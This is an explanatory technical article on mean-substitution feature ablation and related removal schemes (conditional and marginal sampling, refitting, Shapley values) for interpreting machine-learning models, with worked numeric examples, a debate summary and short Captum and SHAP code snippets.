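# Feature ablation by mean substitution: what removing a feature means and how it shifts the statistics a model sees

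## Replacing a feature with its mean to measure importance

Feature ablation methods measure how much a trained model relies on a feature, which is one input variable or a group of inputs treated as one. The analyst removes the feature, runs the model again and measures how much the result changes. Mean substitution, one of the simplest of these methods, replaces the feature's value with its average over a stated population and leaves all other values unchanged. The resulting change in one prediction, or in the model's average error, is the feature's importance score.

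The mean replaces the removed feature's value because most models cannot run with an input missing. A pricing formula with a term for floor area needs a value for it, and a neural network with ten input units needs ten numbers. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fit 26 explanation methods into one framework that treats each as a way of simulating removal. A removal scheme is a rule for computing the output when some features count as absent. A baseline is a fixed value that stands in for an absent feature, such as the mean, the median or zero.

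The method goes back at least to the early 1990s. In *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, Moody and Utans trained a small network to predict corporate bond ratings from ten financial ratios, with data on only 196 firms. To find out which ratios they could drop, they replaced each one in turn with its average and recorded the rise in squared error on the training data. Then they deleted ratios, starting with the one whose replacement raised the error least. The estimated error on new firms was lowest with eight of the ten ratios left.

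### The procedure and its two scores

1. Choose the population that will supply the average.
2. Compute the mean of feature *j* over that population.
3. Copy the input, or every input in a dataset, and write the mean in place of feature *j*.
4. Run the same model on the copy, with its weights unchanged.
5. Take the difference between the two results.

No retraining happens at step 4, so a model with *d* features needs only *d* + 1 passes over the data. What the analyst subtracts at step 5 depends on the question. For a single prediction, the local score is

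*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *j* set to its mean).

Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands, as 50 + 2 × area − age, and the population is the four houses below.

| House | Area (m²) | Age (years) | Actual price | Predicted | Predicted, area at mean | Predicted, age at mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 152 | 150 | 210 | 130 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 155 | 160 | 180 | 170 |
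| C | 100 | 60 | 194 | 190 | 170 | 210 |
| D | 120 | 30 | 259 | 260 | 200 | 250 |

The mean area is 90 and the mean age is 40. Replacing house D's area with the mean lowers the prediction from 260 to 200, so area has a local score of 60. Age has a score of 10, because D is ten years newer than average and the model subtracts one thousand per year of age. Each score compares D with the same house with one feature set to its mean, so the area score doesn't measure the value of having a floor area at all.

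Local scores carry a sign, and that makes them awkward to pool. Across the four houses the scores for area are −60, −20, 20 and 60, which average to zero, although area plainly drives the predictions. The global score avoids the cancellation by measuring error:

average loss with feature *j* at its mean − average loss on the original inputs.

With squared error as the loss, the model's original errors of 2, −5, 4 and −1 give an average loss of 11.5. Setting area to 90 everywhere raises the average loss to 2,011.5, and setting age to 40 everywhere raises it to 261.5. The global scores are therefore 2,000 for area and 250 for age.

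A global score computed from four houses is an estimate, because the houses are a sample. In *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, Merrick gives this kind of score a confidence interval. The interval is the average per-case rise in loss, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the rises divided by the square root of the number of cases. Merrick replaces features with random draws instead of the mean, but the same calculation works for mean substitution if the mean is treated as a known constant.

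### Expectation, variance, covariance and correlation

The expectation of a feature, E[*X*], is its mean over the whole population. The feature's variance is the average squared difference from that mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two features is the average product of their differences from their means, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which has no units and lies between −1 and 1. In the table, area has variance 500 and age 250, their covariance is 100, and their correlation is about 0.28.

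These quantities explain the two global scores. Area has a weight of 2, and 2² × 500 = 2,000; age has a weight of −1, and (−1)² × 250 = 250. The global score equals the squared weight times the variance whenever the model is linear and its errors have zero mean and zero covariance with the feature, as happens on the data used to fit a least-squares regression. If some other constant *c* takes the mean's place, the score becomes

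weight² × (variance + (mean − *c*)²).

The mean is the constant that minimizes this score. With *c* = 0, area would score 4 × (500 + 8,100) = 34,400, and nearly all of that would come from setting the area to zero, which no real house has.

### Which average, and over whom

Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995), in *Selection for Neural Networks*, found the same problem in a network that forecast US industrial production from 48 candidate inputs. Each hidden unit adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted inputs, and training sets that constant while the inputs are at their usual levels. Setting an input to an arbitrary zero removes a contribution that the bias was trained to offset. The researchers shifted every input to mean zero before training, which made zero and the mean the same value. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this equivalence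 in a proof of computational hardness. The proof adds a negated copy and an all-zero copy of each database record, which makes every column's mean 0, so the hardness result for zero replacement also covers mean replacement.

The choice of population can reverse the sign of a local score. House D has 30 m² more than the average of the four houses, and its area scores 60. Compared with detached houses, which average 150 m², it is smaller than average and the score becomes −60, although neither the model nor the house has changed. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) use the mean or the mode (the most common value) "in the population of interest", and they argue that developers and domain experts must choose that population. In their example of a rejected loan, a bank manager may be content to hear that the applicant's income was below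 average. For an applicant who wants to know how to get approved, a comparison with similar people whose applications succeeded is more useful. That comparison requires a replacement value predicted from the applicant's other details.

When a feature is skewed, the choice between mean and median can change the sign of a local score. Take five incomes, in thousands, of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 190. Their mean is 60 and their median is 30. A model that adds one point per thousand of income gives an applicant on 50 a local score of −10 with the mean and 20 with the median. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) use the median as their constant for tabular data and consider it more meaningful than zero. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) tested different baselines with four attribution models on tabular datasets and found that the baseline could dramatically affect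 how well the scores separated important features from unimportant ones.

An average doesn't have to resemble any real case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image.

### Features replaced together

Replacing features one at a time can miss what they do jointly. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a case with three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and the scoring rule

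*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃,

where the system acts if the total reaches 1. The total is 22. Setting *A*₁ alone to the baseline, here zero, leaves 11, and so does setting *A*₂ alone; the system still acts. Only when both go to zero together does the total fall to 0 and the decision change. Meanwhile *A*₃ looks like the most important feature by its effect on the total, which drops to 2 without it, yet removing it leaves the decision as it was. An analyst who suspects that two inputs back each other up should therefore replace them as a group and report the group's score.

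The columns that encode a category should almost always be replaced together. Models usually take a category in one-hot form, with one column per possible value, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. If half of all houses have gas heating, 30% electric and 20% oil, the mean of the three columns is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which describes no actual house. A linear model still produces a meaningful result from this vector. If the three types have effects of 0, −10 and −20 on price, the vector contributes −7, the average heating effect in the population. But a decision tree that tests whether each column exceeds 0.5 treats the vector as a house with no heating type. Replacing only one column is worse, since a gas-heated house becomes (0.5, 0, 0) if the gas column is replaced, or (1, 0.3, 0) if the electric column is.

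Hameed and colleagues avoid the impossible vector by substituting the most common category, so the altered input stays valid. They also give each categorical feature one rank, based on the sum of its columns' scores, and they observed smoother ablation curves as a result (an ablation curve plots performance as features are replaced one after another in order of claimed importance). Even ordinary data can produce many such columns. In Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, a worked example on census records, 12 features become 49 columns, 45 of which come from eight categorical features. Seldon shows two ways to score a categorical feature, either altering its columns together or scoring them separately and adding the scores. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) uses the second method,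 summing contributions back to the original clinical variable. With mean substitution, the two methods agree for a linear model but can differ when the columns interact.

### Local and global means in time series

When a forecasting model sees a sliding window of recent values, a feature can be replaced with its local mean, taken over the current window (say, the last 30 days), or its global mean, taken over the whole series. In *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) compared the two on household electricity use and drugstore sales, with three kinds of model. They ranked the entries of each window by importance score, replaced the ten highest-ranked with random values and measured how much the forecast changed. A good ranking should produce a large change. For a recurrent network on the electricity data, the average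 upward-contribution score was 0.086 with global means and 0.069 with local ones. The global mean did better in every comparison, including those on a second measure.

A likely reason is that a window's own mean still carries information about the window. A shop's December average reflects the month's high sales, so replacing one December day with it removes that day's departure from the month but keeps the seasonal effect. This may suit an analyst who is studying a single unusual day. In the experiment, however, both kinds of mean did little better than a random ranking for the weakest of the three models on the second measure.

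### The baseline as a software setting

Captum's *Feature Ablation* tool, part of an interpretability library for the PyTorch framework, leaves the removal value to the user. For a house-price model with columns for area, age and three heating types, mean substitution looks like this:

```python
means = X_train.mean(dim=0, keepdim=True)
groups = torch.tensor([[0, 1, 2, 2, 2]])
scores = FeatureAblation(model).attribute(
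    x, baselines=means, feature_mask=groups)
```

The `baselines` argument holds the replacement values, and `feature_mask` gives the three heating columns the same number so that Captum replaces them together and gives them one score. Without a `baselines` argument, Captum substitutes zero rather than the mean, without a warning. Captum always subtracts the altered output from the original, so if the user passes it a function that returns the loss, important features get negative scores, the opposite sign from the global score above.

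The widely used SHAP library takes a background dataset instead of a single baseline. It computes Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could join the model. SHAP fills in absent features with values from the background rows, so if the background is a single row of feature means, it replaces each absent feature with its mean.

### Other removal schemes and a correlated pair

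Marginal sampling replaces a removed feature with values drawn from the data regardless of the kept features, then averages the model's results over many draws. Merrick's scores work this way. Conditional sampling draws only from the values the feature takes given the kept features, so the floor area for a seven-room house comes from other seven-room houses. Refitting trains a new model without the feature and compares its performance with the original's. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) recommends refitting for gamma-ray telescope data, which has about ten features, so one training run per feature is practical. Researchers disagree about which scheme counts as removal.

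Much of that disagreement concerns correlated features. Suppose *X*₁ is the floor area of a home and *X*₂ is its number of rooms, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the pair follows a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, homes with *X*₁ = 2 have an average *X*₂ of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A model that adds the two features outputs 3.8 for a home at (2, 1.8). Mean substitution sets *X*₂ to its mean of 0, which moves the home to (2, 0), with a very large floor area and an average number of rooms. The output falls to 2, so *X*₂ receives a local score of 1.8.

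## What "absent" can mean for a model that needs every input

The room count scored 1.8 because mean substitution gave a very large home an average number of rooms. Someone who didn't know the room count would expect a value of about 1.8 based on the floor area, and the model's expected output would stay at 3.8. The room count therefore scores 0 if "absent" means unknown.

A feature can be absent in at least four senses, and each requires a different removal scheme. The last column below gives the output for the home at (2, 1.8) with the room count removed, assuming the target is exactly the sum of the two features.

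| What "absent" means | The analyst's question | Removal scheme | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is unknown | What does the model predict, on average, for cases that share the known values? | Conditional sampling | 3.8 |
| The value is set to something typical | How does this case compare with the same case at an ordinary value? | Mean substitution or another baseline | 2 |
| The value is set independently of everything else | How does the output respond when this input varies on its own? | Marginal sampling | 2 |
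| The feature never existed in training | What could a model predict without it? | Refitting | 3.8 |

The outputs fall into two pairs only because this model is linear and accurate. Conditional sampling and refitting both use floor area in place of the room count. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that the two agree when every model is the best possible one for its inputs. If faulty training had left a weight of 5 on the room count, conditional sampling would give 2 + 5 × 1.8 = 11, because it describes the faulty model. A properly trained model without the feature would still give 3.8. Mean substitution and marginal sampling can differ when the model isn't linear. For example, a decision tree that adds 1 for homes with *X*₂ above 1 adds nothing at the mean, but it adds 0.16 on average under marginal sampling because about 16% of homes lie above that level.

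Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that most explanation methods simulate not knowing a feature's value by filling in a default such as the mean. For this home, the default is 1.8 standard deviations below what a sensible person who didn't know the value would guess.

### The rejected applicant

In the loan example from the previous section, the score for income depends on which typical value replaces it. Suppose a rejected applicant earns 40,000 a year, the average applicant earns 60,000, and approved applicants with similar debts, age and loan size earn 48,000 on average. If the model adds one point per thousand of income, the applicant's income scores −20 against the average applicant and −8 against the similar approved ones.

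Ordinary mean substitution gives a score of −20, which suits the bank manager, but the applicant will find −8 more useful. The −8 does not come from conditional sampling, which would treat the income as unknown and average over all similar applicants, including the rejected ones.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) measured how the choice of comparison group changes feature attributions, using loan data from Lending Club, a US lending platform. One high-income borrower was rejected with a predicted default score of 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applications. When the comparison group was all applications, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. When it was accepted applications only, whose average score was 0.05, those three features received 0.02, 0.02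 and 0.03. A borrower who saw only the first set of attributions would conclude that income and debt played no part in the rejection.

Accepted applicants as a group may still be a poor comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that they can be very different from the person who wants the explanation, and distinguishes comparing that person with similar accepted users from the more generic comparison with all accepted users. The choice of group doesn't always matter, though. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explained one credit applicant against all applicants, against defaulters and against repayers. The explanations against all applicants and repayers were alike because the data contained far more of one outcome than the other.

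An analyst can also build the comparison around what the applicant can change. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on fixed features such as age, so that only changeable features, such as a missing high-school diploma, can receive a score. This baseline is useful to the applicant, but an auditor should avoid it because it would hide any penalty the model attaches to age.

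All of these comparisons fit a finding from psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. Merrick and Taly build on this finding. For example, a student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−. Many importance scores instead use the model's average output as the normal case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no possible input with that output.

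### Consistency with the data distribution

Covert, Lundberg and Lee argue that only one removal scheme is consistent with both the model and the data. Given all the inputs, a classifier estimates the probability of an outcome, and a regression model estimates an average. When some features are absent, the researchers interpret the output as the same kind of estimate, given only the remaining inputs.

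On that reading, the laws of probability tie the two estimates together. Suppose a model gives low-income renters a default probability of 0.2 and low-income homeowners 0.1, and 80% of low-income applicants rent. If housing is unknown, the probability for a low-income applicant has to be

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Any other number contradicts either the model's own estimates or the 80%. Covert and colleagues prove the general version for classification and for regression. Once the distribution of the inputs is fixed, exactly one rule is consistent with it:

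output with only the features in *S* known = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ].

The analyst averages the model's output over the values the missing features can take, given the known ones. When the analyst uses the data's true distribution, this rule is conditional sampling.

Other schemes can still be consistent with a different population. If half of all applicants rent, marginal sampling gives a low-income applicant 0.15. That would be correct if renting were unrelated to income. Setting housing to "owner" gives 0.1, which would be correct if everybody owned a home.

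A fixed baseline, as in the last case, gives the missing feature the same value whatever the known features are. Covert and colleagues therefore find it consistent only with a constant distribution, which puts all its mass on the baseline values. For the four houses in the previous section, mean substitution is consistent only with a market where every house has 90 m² and is 40 years old.

Taken literally, that market doesn't contain house D (120 m², 30 years old), and the expected price is undefined for a case that can't occur. Sundararajan and Najmi avoid this problem by proving that for any case and any baseline, there is a distribution under which conditional sampling comes as close as one likes to the baseline scores. In one such distribution, the features are independent, and each takes its baseline value with probability 1 − ε and the explained case's value with probability ε, where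 ε is tiny. A house of 120 m² in this market is almost certainly 40 years old, so its expected price is very close to 50 + 240 − 40 = 250, the figure that mean substitution gave for house D with age removed.

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. If the model's estimates for renters and owners are wrong, the average of 0.18 is wrong too. The conditional distribution is also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average over the rows of the dataset that match the known values, but with continuous measurements, often only the case itself matches. Sundararajan and Najmi show that whichever feature comes first then identifies the case and receives all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same Shapley value. They tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression, with data on 442 patients. After they added a tiny amount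 of noise to the data, all ten features received identical scores, although the model used only three.

### Removal as an intervention on the program

The opposing view starts from the difference between seeing a value and setting it. A buyer who learns that a home has a large floor area should expect more rooms, but an analyst who types a larger floor area into a pricing program adds no rooms to the home. Seeing a value calls for an observational average, taken over cases that have that value, while setting it calls for an interventional average, which describes what happens when somebody changes the value and leaves the rest alone.

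Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that removing a feature from a model belongs with setting. They separate the real features of an object from the numbers that someone plugs into the program. Out in the world, floor area and room count may influence each other or share a cause. Inside the program, the inputs are the only causes of the output. An intervention cuts the link between an input and the real feature it normally copies, so the value of one input carries no information about the others. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set,

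E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ)] = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)],

where *X*ᵣ stands for the removed inputs, drawn from their usual joint distribution. The right-hand side is marginal sampling. An analyst can compute it without knowing anything about causes in the real world.

The theory behind the SHAP library defined a feature's absence through conditional averages, but the software approximated them with marginal averages, which were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues responded that the marginal averages were the right definition, and that researchers working on better estimates of the conditional averages were making SHAP worse.

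Their main example is a program with two binary inputs that returns the first and ignores the second, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In the data, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, and both are 1 half the time. The table gives the output when only some inputs are known, with mean substitution for comparison.

| Known inputs | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling | Mean substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
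| *x*₁ only | *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |
| *x*₂ only | *x*₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |

The schemes differ only in the third row. Someone who knows *x*₂ also knows *x*₁, so conditional sampling recovers the output exactly. The Shapley value of *x*₂ averages its effect over the two possible orders. If *x*₂ joins first, it moves the output from 1/2 to *x*₁. If it joins second, it changes nothing. Its score is therefore

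½ × (*x*₁ − ½) + ½ × 0 = *x*₁/2 − 1/4,

which is 1/4 when the inputs are 1 and −1/4 when they are 0. The program never reads *x*₂, yet *x*₂ gets half the credit. Marginal sampling and mean substitution both give it 0.

Conditional sampling has a different problem when the analyst removes one feature at a time from the full input. When *x*₁ is removed, the sampler can still recover its value from *x*₂, so the output doesn't change and *x*₁ scores 0. *x*₂ also scores 0, so neither feature appears to matter, even though the output is a copy of *x*₁.

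A feature the model doesn't use can receive credit even if it isn't an exact copy of one the model does use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the conditional scores for a linear model of two standardized features. If one feature has zero weight, its score is half the correlation between the features, times the other feature's weight, times the zero-weight feature's own value. If a model priced the home at (2, 1.8) by floor area alone, with a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the room count would still receive 0.45 × 1.8 = 0.81.

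Such scores can mislead an auditor. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company's model that recommends every man and no women. In their data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, conditional sampling gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, as if the model used both. Marginal sampling gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting.

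Sundararajan and Najmi found a case where a conditional score moves in the wrong direction. The model is 100*x* + *y*, and the data contain only the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. The score of *y* is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1), even though raising *y* from 0 to 1 raises the output. With mean substitution, *y* scores −2/3 at (1, 0) and 1/3 at (1, 1), as one would expect from the formula.

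These cases show that conditional scores don't describe the program's arithmetic, but they may still describe the evidence correctly. In the last example, *y* = 0 occurs only together with *x* = 1, so a person who learns that *y* is 0 knows the output is 100, well above the average of 67.3. That is a good reason for a positive score if "absent" means unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the usual axioms for Shapley values still hold for the averages from conditional sampling; the axioms fail only as statements about the model itself.

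Rozenfeld takes the objection further and calls conditional sampling unsound. He shows that, for two features, its scores are the average of the scores obtained by assuming that the first feature causes the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse. Neither assumption has to be true, so in his view the method treats correlation as causation. This is a good argument against reading the scores as causal effects. It has less force against Covert and colleagues, who interpret the scores in terms of prediction from partial information. A doctor can predict a test result from a patient's symptoms without believing that the symptoms cause it.

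Rozenfeld concedes that marginal sampling has a drawback too, because it can create unrealistic combinations of inputs. If a model takes age and possession of a driving licence as inputs, replacing one independently of the other will produce licensed drivers under 16. He treats this as a practical problem caused by thin data and poor extrapolation. But no amount of real data will contain twelve-year-old licence holders, and accidents of training may determine what the model outputs for them. A marginal score accurately reflects those outputs, even though no real applicant will ever trigger them.

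### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither side is right in general. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the inputs it uses. Observational scores spread credit over features that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data.

For the first case they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten features to their means in that order and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with interventional rankings than with observational ones. This is less of a discovery than it looks. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, and for a linear function the interventional score equals

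weight × (value − mean),

which is exactly the change that mean substitution produces. The test therefore favoured interventional scores from the start, and Chen and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the result. The test does establish that observational scores can direct an applicant to features that have no effect on the decision.

In the second case, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because a dropped gene could still get a nonzero score through its correlation with a kept one. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want that. However, interventional scores also improved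 when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the observational calculation had taken six hours on a laptop.

Both sides appeal to fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an observational score will make a model seem to use a protected feature that it ignores. Chen and colleagues find this behaviour useful because it could reveal that a model relies on proxies for an excluded sensitive feature, though they add that a plain correlation analysis can also find proxies. They left body mass index out of a mortality model trained on health-survey data from 25,535 people, and observational scores still gave it some importance because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. Both sides have a point, but the observational score should have its own name because it reflects information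 about a feature rather than the model's use of it.

Some researchers also want scores to reflect causes in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) considers a bike-rental model that uses temperature and ignores the season. Two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, get the same interventional explanation, although 13 °C is cool for that autumn and warm for that winter. Mean substitution also treats the days alike, because it compares both with the yearly average. Heskes and colleagues apply the intervention to the real features instead of the program's inputs, so season gets credit for its effect on temperature. When two features are correlated only through a shared cause, the one the model ignores gets no credit, whereas conditional sampling would give it some. This method requires the analyst to supply at least part of the causal structure.

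*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the conditional and marginal versions "a source of controversy". *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result, because the kept values carry no information about the removed ones.

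### Where mean substitution stands

Two separate choices distinguish mean substitution from other ways of removing a feature. The first is whether the replacement value can depend on the values of the kept features. The second is whether the analyst runs the model once on an average value, or runs it many times on different values and averages the outputs.

| | One run on an average value | Many runs, outputs averaged |
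|---|---|---|
| Kept values ignored | Mean substitution | Marginal sampling |
| Kept values used | Conditional mean | Conditional sampling |

Covert and Janzing disagree about the rows of this table, and mean substitution is consistent with Janzing's position. It is an intervention that sets one input to a number chosen in advance, regardless of the other inputs, so an input that the program doesn't use always scores 0.

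Marginal sampling compares the input with many real cases and averages the results, whereas mean substitution averages the cases first and makes one comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a fixed baseline as the deterministic limit of marginal sampling, which it calls the interventional approach, with a single reference point in place of a distribution. Merrick and Taly prove that the marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed against each reference case separately. For a linear model, averaging before or after the comparison gives the same result. Covert and colleagues treat the mean as a rough substitute for conditional sampling, valid if the features are independent and the model is linear.

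Separate comparisons show variation that a single comparison can't. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bike rentals for a certain hour, and the hour of the day received an average score of only 3. Yet in over 60% of the separate comparisons, the hour had the largest score of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. An analyst who uses marginal sampling can see from the spread that these scores cancel out, but mean substitution gives only one score.

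The two schemes also differ when the analyst removes several features together. Take the model *x*₁ × *x*₂ and the earlier data, in which both inputs are 0 or both are 1. With both removed, marginal sampling draws whole rows, so the output is 0 or 1 equally often and averages 1/2. Mean substitution sets both inputs to 1/2, so the output is 1/4. Mean substitution discards the dependence among the removed features, which the intervention of Janzing and colleagues preserves.

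But keeping that dependence makes marginal sampling inconsistent. If only *x*₁ is known, it gives 0 for *x*₁ = 0 and 1/2 for *x*₁ = 1. These average to 1/4, but it gives 1/2 when nothing is known. Mean substitution gives 1/4 both ways, so it is consistent in this example, although the model's true average output is 1/2. Conditional sampling gives 0 and 1 when *x*₁ is known, which average to the 1/2 it gives when nothing is known.

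## When the prediction at the mean equals the average prediction

Conditional sampling averages the model's outputs over many values of the removed features, while mean substitution computes one output at their mean. The two results are equal if the removed features are independent of the kept ones and the model is linear in the removed features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and offered these two assumptions as optional shortcuts for computing the conditional average. Covert and colleagues cite the assumptions as a partial justification for mean substitution, for anyone who accepts the conditional average as the target.

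### From the conditional average to the mean

The derivation starts from the conditional average and makes one assumption at a time:

E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]

= E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)], if the removed features are independent of the kept ones

= *f*(*x*ₛ, E[*X*ᵣ]), if *f* is also linear in the removed features.

The independence step replaces conditional sampling with marginal sampling, which discards any information the kept features carry about the removed ones. The linearity step moves the average inside the model, which discards the spread of the removed features and any dependence among them, leaving only their means.

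Both steps can fail at once. An example is a model that adds the floor area to the square of the room count, applied to the homes from the earlier sections, where both features are standardized and have a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the model's output with the room count removed.

| Removal scheme | Floor area = 2 | Floor area = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional sampling | 5.43 | 0.19 |
| Marginal sampling | 3 | 1 |
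| Mean substitution | 2 | 0 |

Among homes with a floor area of 2, the room count has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so its square averages 1.8² + 0.19 = 3.43. Across all homes the square averages 1. For the large home, the independence step therefore introduces an error of 2.43, and the linearity step adds another 1. For the home of average size, the two errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so mean substitution comes closer to the conditional average than marginal sampling does, even though it relies on an extra false assumption.

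Covert and colleagues say that the two assumptions rarely both hold in practice, particularly for the complex models that most need explaining. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, recommends against assuming independence because doing so often gives incorrect values on real data. The package includes that option only for reference.

If *f* is linear in the removed features, its average prediction given the kept features equals *f* at the conditional mean of the removed ones. Chen and colleagues use this fact so that, for a linear model, they only have to estimate the average of the missing inputs given the known ones, not their full distribution. Mean substitution is then exact whenever the kept features leave the average of the removed ones unchanged, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, large homes might vary more in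 age than small homes but have the same average age. Age and size would be dependent, but setting age to its mean would still give a linear model's exact average prediction.

The same reasoning applies to global scores. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines a model's performance without a feature by the loss of its conditional average prediction, and calls the rise in loss after mean substitution "mean importance". When both assumptions hold, the two predictions are equal in every case, so their losses are equal too.

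SHAP's software has moved away from the linearity step. Deep SHAP, the version for neural networks, originally compared each case with a single reference input equal to the mean. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) showed that it should instead average separate comparisons with many background cases, which agrees with Merrick and Taly's result.

### Products of different features

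The linearity assumption is stronger than necessary. Suppose a model multiplies a home's floor area by the local price per square metre, and the analyst removes both features. The product isn't linear, but if the features are independent, its average equals the product of their averages. With means of 90 m² and 3,000 per m², the average output and the output at the means are both 270,000.

This works for any function that is linear in each removed feature separately: if one removed feature varies and everything else stays fixed, the output follows a straight line. With two removed features, such a function has the form

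*a* + *bX*₁ + *cX*₂ + *dX*₁*X*₂.

The coefficients can depend on the kept features in any way, including through squares and thresholds. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent of each other and of the kept features, the average of each term equals its value at the means.

Independence among the removed features matters here, though it doesn't for a fully linear model. If large homes tend to be in cheaper districts, with a covariance of −10,000 between area and price per square metre, the average output falls to 260,000 while the output at the means stays at 270,000. In the earlier example with the model *x*₁ × *x*₂ and two identical inputs, marginal sampling gave 1/2 and mean substitution gave 1/4. The difference is the covariance of the inputs, 1/4.

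The scoring rule from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃, is also linear in each feature separately. If each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, the average score is 6, which is also the score when all three features are set to 0.5. The decision at the means, however, differs from the average decision. The system acts when the score is at least 1, which happens in 75% of cases, but it always acts when all three features are set to 0.5.

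The choice of output scale can matter in the same way. Suppose a logistic regression has log odds of −3 + 2*x*, and *x* is 1 or −1 equally often. Mean substitution gives log odds of −3, which equals the average log odds. It gives a probability of 0.047, but the average probability is 0.138. Log odds are therefore the better scale for making the approximation hold, although readers may find probabilities easier to understand.

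### The error from curvature

For a smooth function of one removed feature, a Taylor expansion gives the approximate error. At a distance *d* from the mean *m*,

*f*(*m* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*m*) + slope × *d* + ½ × curvature × *d*².

The average deviation *d* from the mean is zero across the population, so the slope term averages to zero. The average of *d*² is the variance, so the average output exceeds the output at the mean by about half the curvature times the variance.

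With several removed features, the curvature becomes a square table of numbers, the Hessian matrix. Each diagonal entry tells how fast the slope in one feature changes as that same feature rises, and each off-diagonal entry tells how fast the slope in one feature changes as a different feature rises. The error is then

average output − output at the mean ≈ ½ tr(*H*Σ),

where *H* is the Hessian at the means of the removed features, with the kept features at their actual values, and Σ is the table of the removed features' variances and covariances. To compute tr(*H*Σ), the trace of the product, the analyst multiplies each Hessian entry by the matching entry of Σ and adds up the results.

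The simplest check is *f* = *x*² with a feature of mean 0 and variance 1. The curvature is 2, so the formula gives ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. This is exact because the average output is 1 and the output at the mean is 0. For a product of two features, the Hessian's diagonal entries are 0 and both off-diagonal entries are 1, so the formula gives the covariance, as in the housing example. If the features are independent, the covariance is zero and so is the error.

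The formula is exact for quadratic functions and can be badly wrong for others. The table compares it with the true gap for a standard normal feature.

| Model | Average output | Output at the mean | True gap | Gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x* + 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e^*x* | 1.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| *x* − 0.1 if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
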